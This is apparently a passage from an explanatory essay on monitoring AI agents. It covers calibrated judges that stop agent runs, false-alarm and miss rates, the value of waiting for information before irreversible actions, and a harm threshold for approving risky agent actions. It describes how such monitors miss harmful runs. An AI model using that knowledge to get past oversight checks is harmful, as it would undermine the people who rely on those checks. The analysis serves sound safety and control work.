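Even if the judge's scores are well calibrated, a rule that uses them to stop runs can stop many that would have succeeded. Suppose a judge gives 99% of runs a 0.5% chance of success and the rest a 50% chance, and is right about both groups. A rule that stops every run with a chance of 1% or less would stop about half of the runs that would have succeeded.

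On one set of factual questions, with false alarms limited to 40%, Sadhuka and colleagues flagged 78% of the failing runs and 31% of the successful ones. Applying the same limit directly to the judge's scores flagged 84% of failing runs but also 60% of successful ones. On a set of mathematics problems, stopping unpromising runs early kept 86% of the agent's original accuracy while using 84% of the tokens. The experiments used older models on questions with known answers, not on actions with lasting effects.

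By default, the guarantee limits only false alarms, not the share of bad runs that the test misses, which was 22% in the first example. For dangerous actions, missing a bad run is the more important error. Sadhuka and colleagues note that the test can be reversed, so that it assumes each run will fail until the scores provide enough evidence of success. To keep missed failures below 1% with 95% confidence, a developer would need about 300 past runs known to have failed. With fewer, the reversed test would never clear any run.

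An alarm also comes too late to prevent anything the agent has already done. Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs and found that restoring the agent's own earlier state would have been enough in only 35. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again.

### When waiting is worth its cost

Waiting is another way to reduce the chance of harm, if useful information is coming. The economists Arrow and Fisher (1974) developed this idea in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* for decisions such as whether to build on wild land. An owner who preserves the land this year can still build next year, but she can't get the wild land back once she has built on it.

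Suppose a company pays $100 a quarter to store an archive and is planning for the next two quarters. An audit at the end of the first quarter will show whether the company needs the archive. There is a 5% chance that it does, in which case having deleted the archive would cost $3,000.

| Choice | Average result over two quarters |
|---|---|
| Delete now | $200 saved − $150 expected loss = $50 |
| Keep for both quarters | $0 |
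| Wait for the audit, then delete if nobody needs it | 95% × $100 = $95 |

Deleting the archive now passes the earlier threshold because it is better on average than keeping it, but waiting is better still, by $45. This $45 is the value of waiting as defined in the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of an economics manual: the gain over the better of the two immediate choices.

Waiting is worthwhile only because the audit provides information. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, makes the same point about investments, where postponing a decision gains nothing if nobody learns anything in the meantime. If the company canceled the audit, waiting would give up the $50 from deleting now. A less thorough audit might not be worth waiting for either. To justify waiting in this example, the audit would have to reveal a need for the archive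 at least 69% of the time when there is one.

Waiting can also cost more than the information is worth. If storage cost more than about $143 a quarter, the company would do better on average to delete the archive immediately and accept the risk.

Sometimes waiting itself does harm. OECD gives the example of climate policy, where acting early may commit money that nobody can recover, but waiting allows more warming that nobody can reverse. An agent that finds a leaked password faces a similar choice. Canceling the password may break a service that customers use, while waiting for approval gives an attacker more time. If not acting costs $D$ on average, whether or not the action turns out to be good, the threshold becomes

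$$p < \frac{B+D}{B+L}.$$

With L = 1,000B and D = 10B, the highest acceptable chance of harm rises from 0.1% to 1.1%. Approval by the check that catches 89% of harmful actions would then be enough, because it leaves a 0.2% chance of harm. Approval by the check that catches 13.6% would still not be enough.
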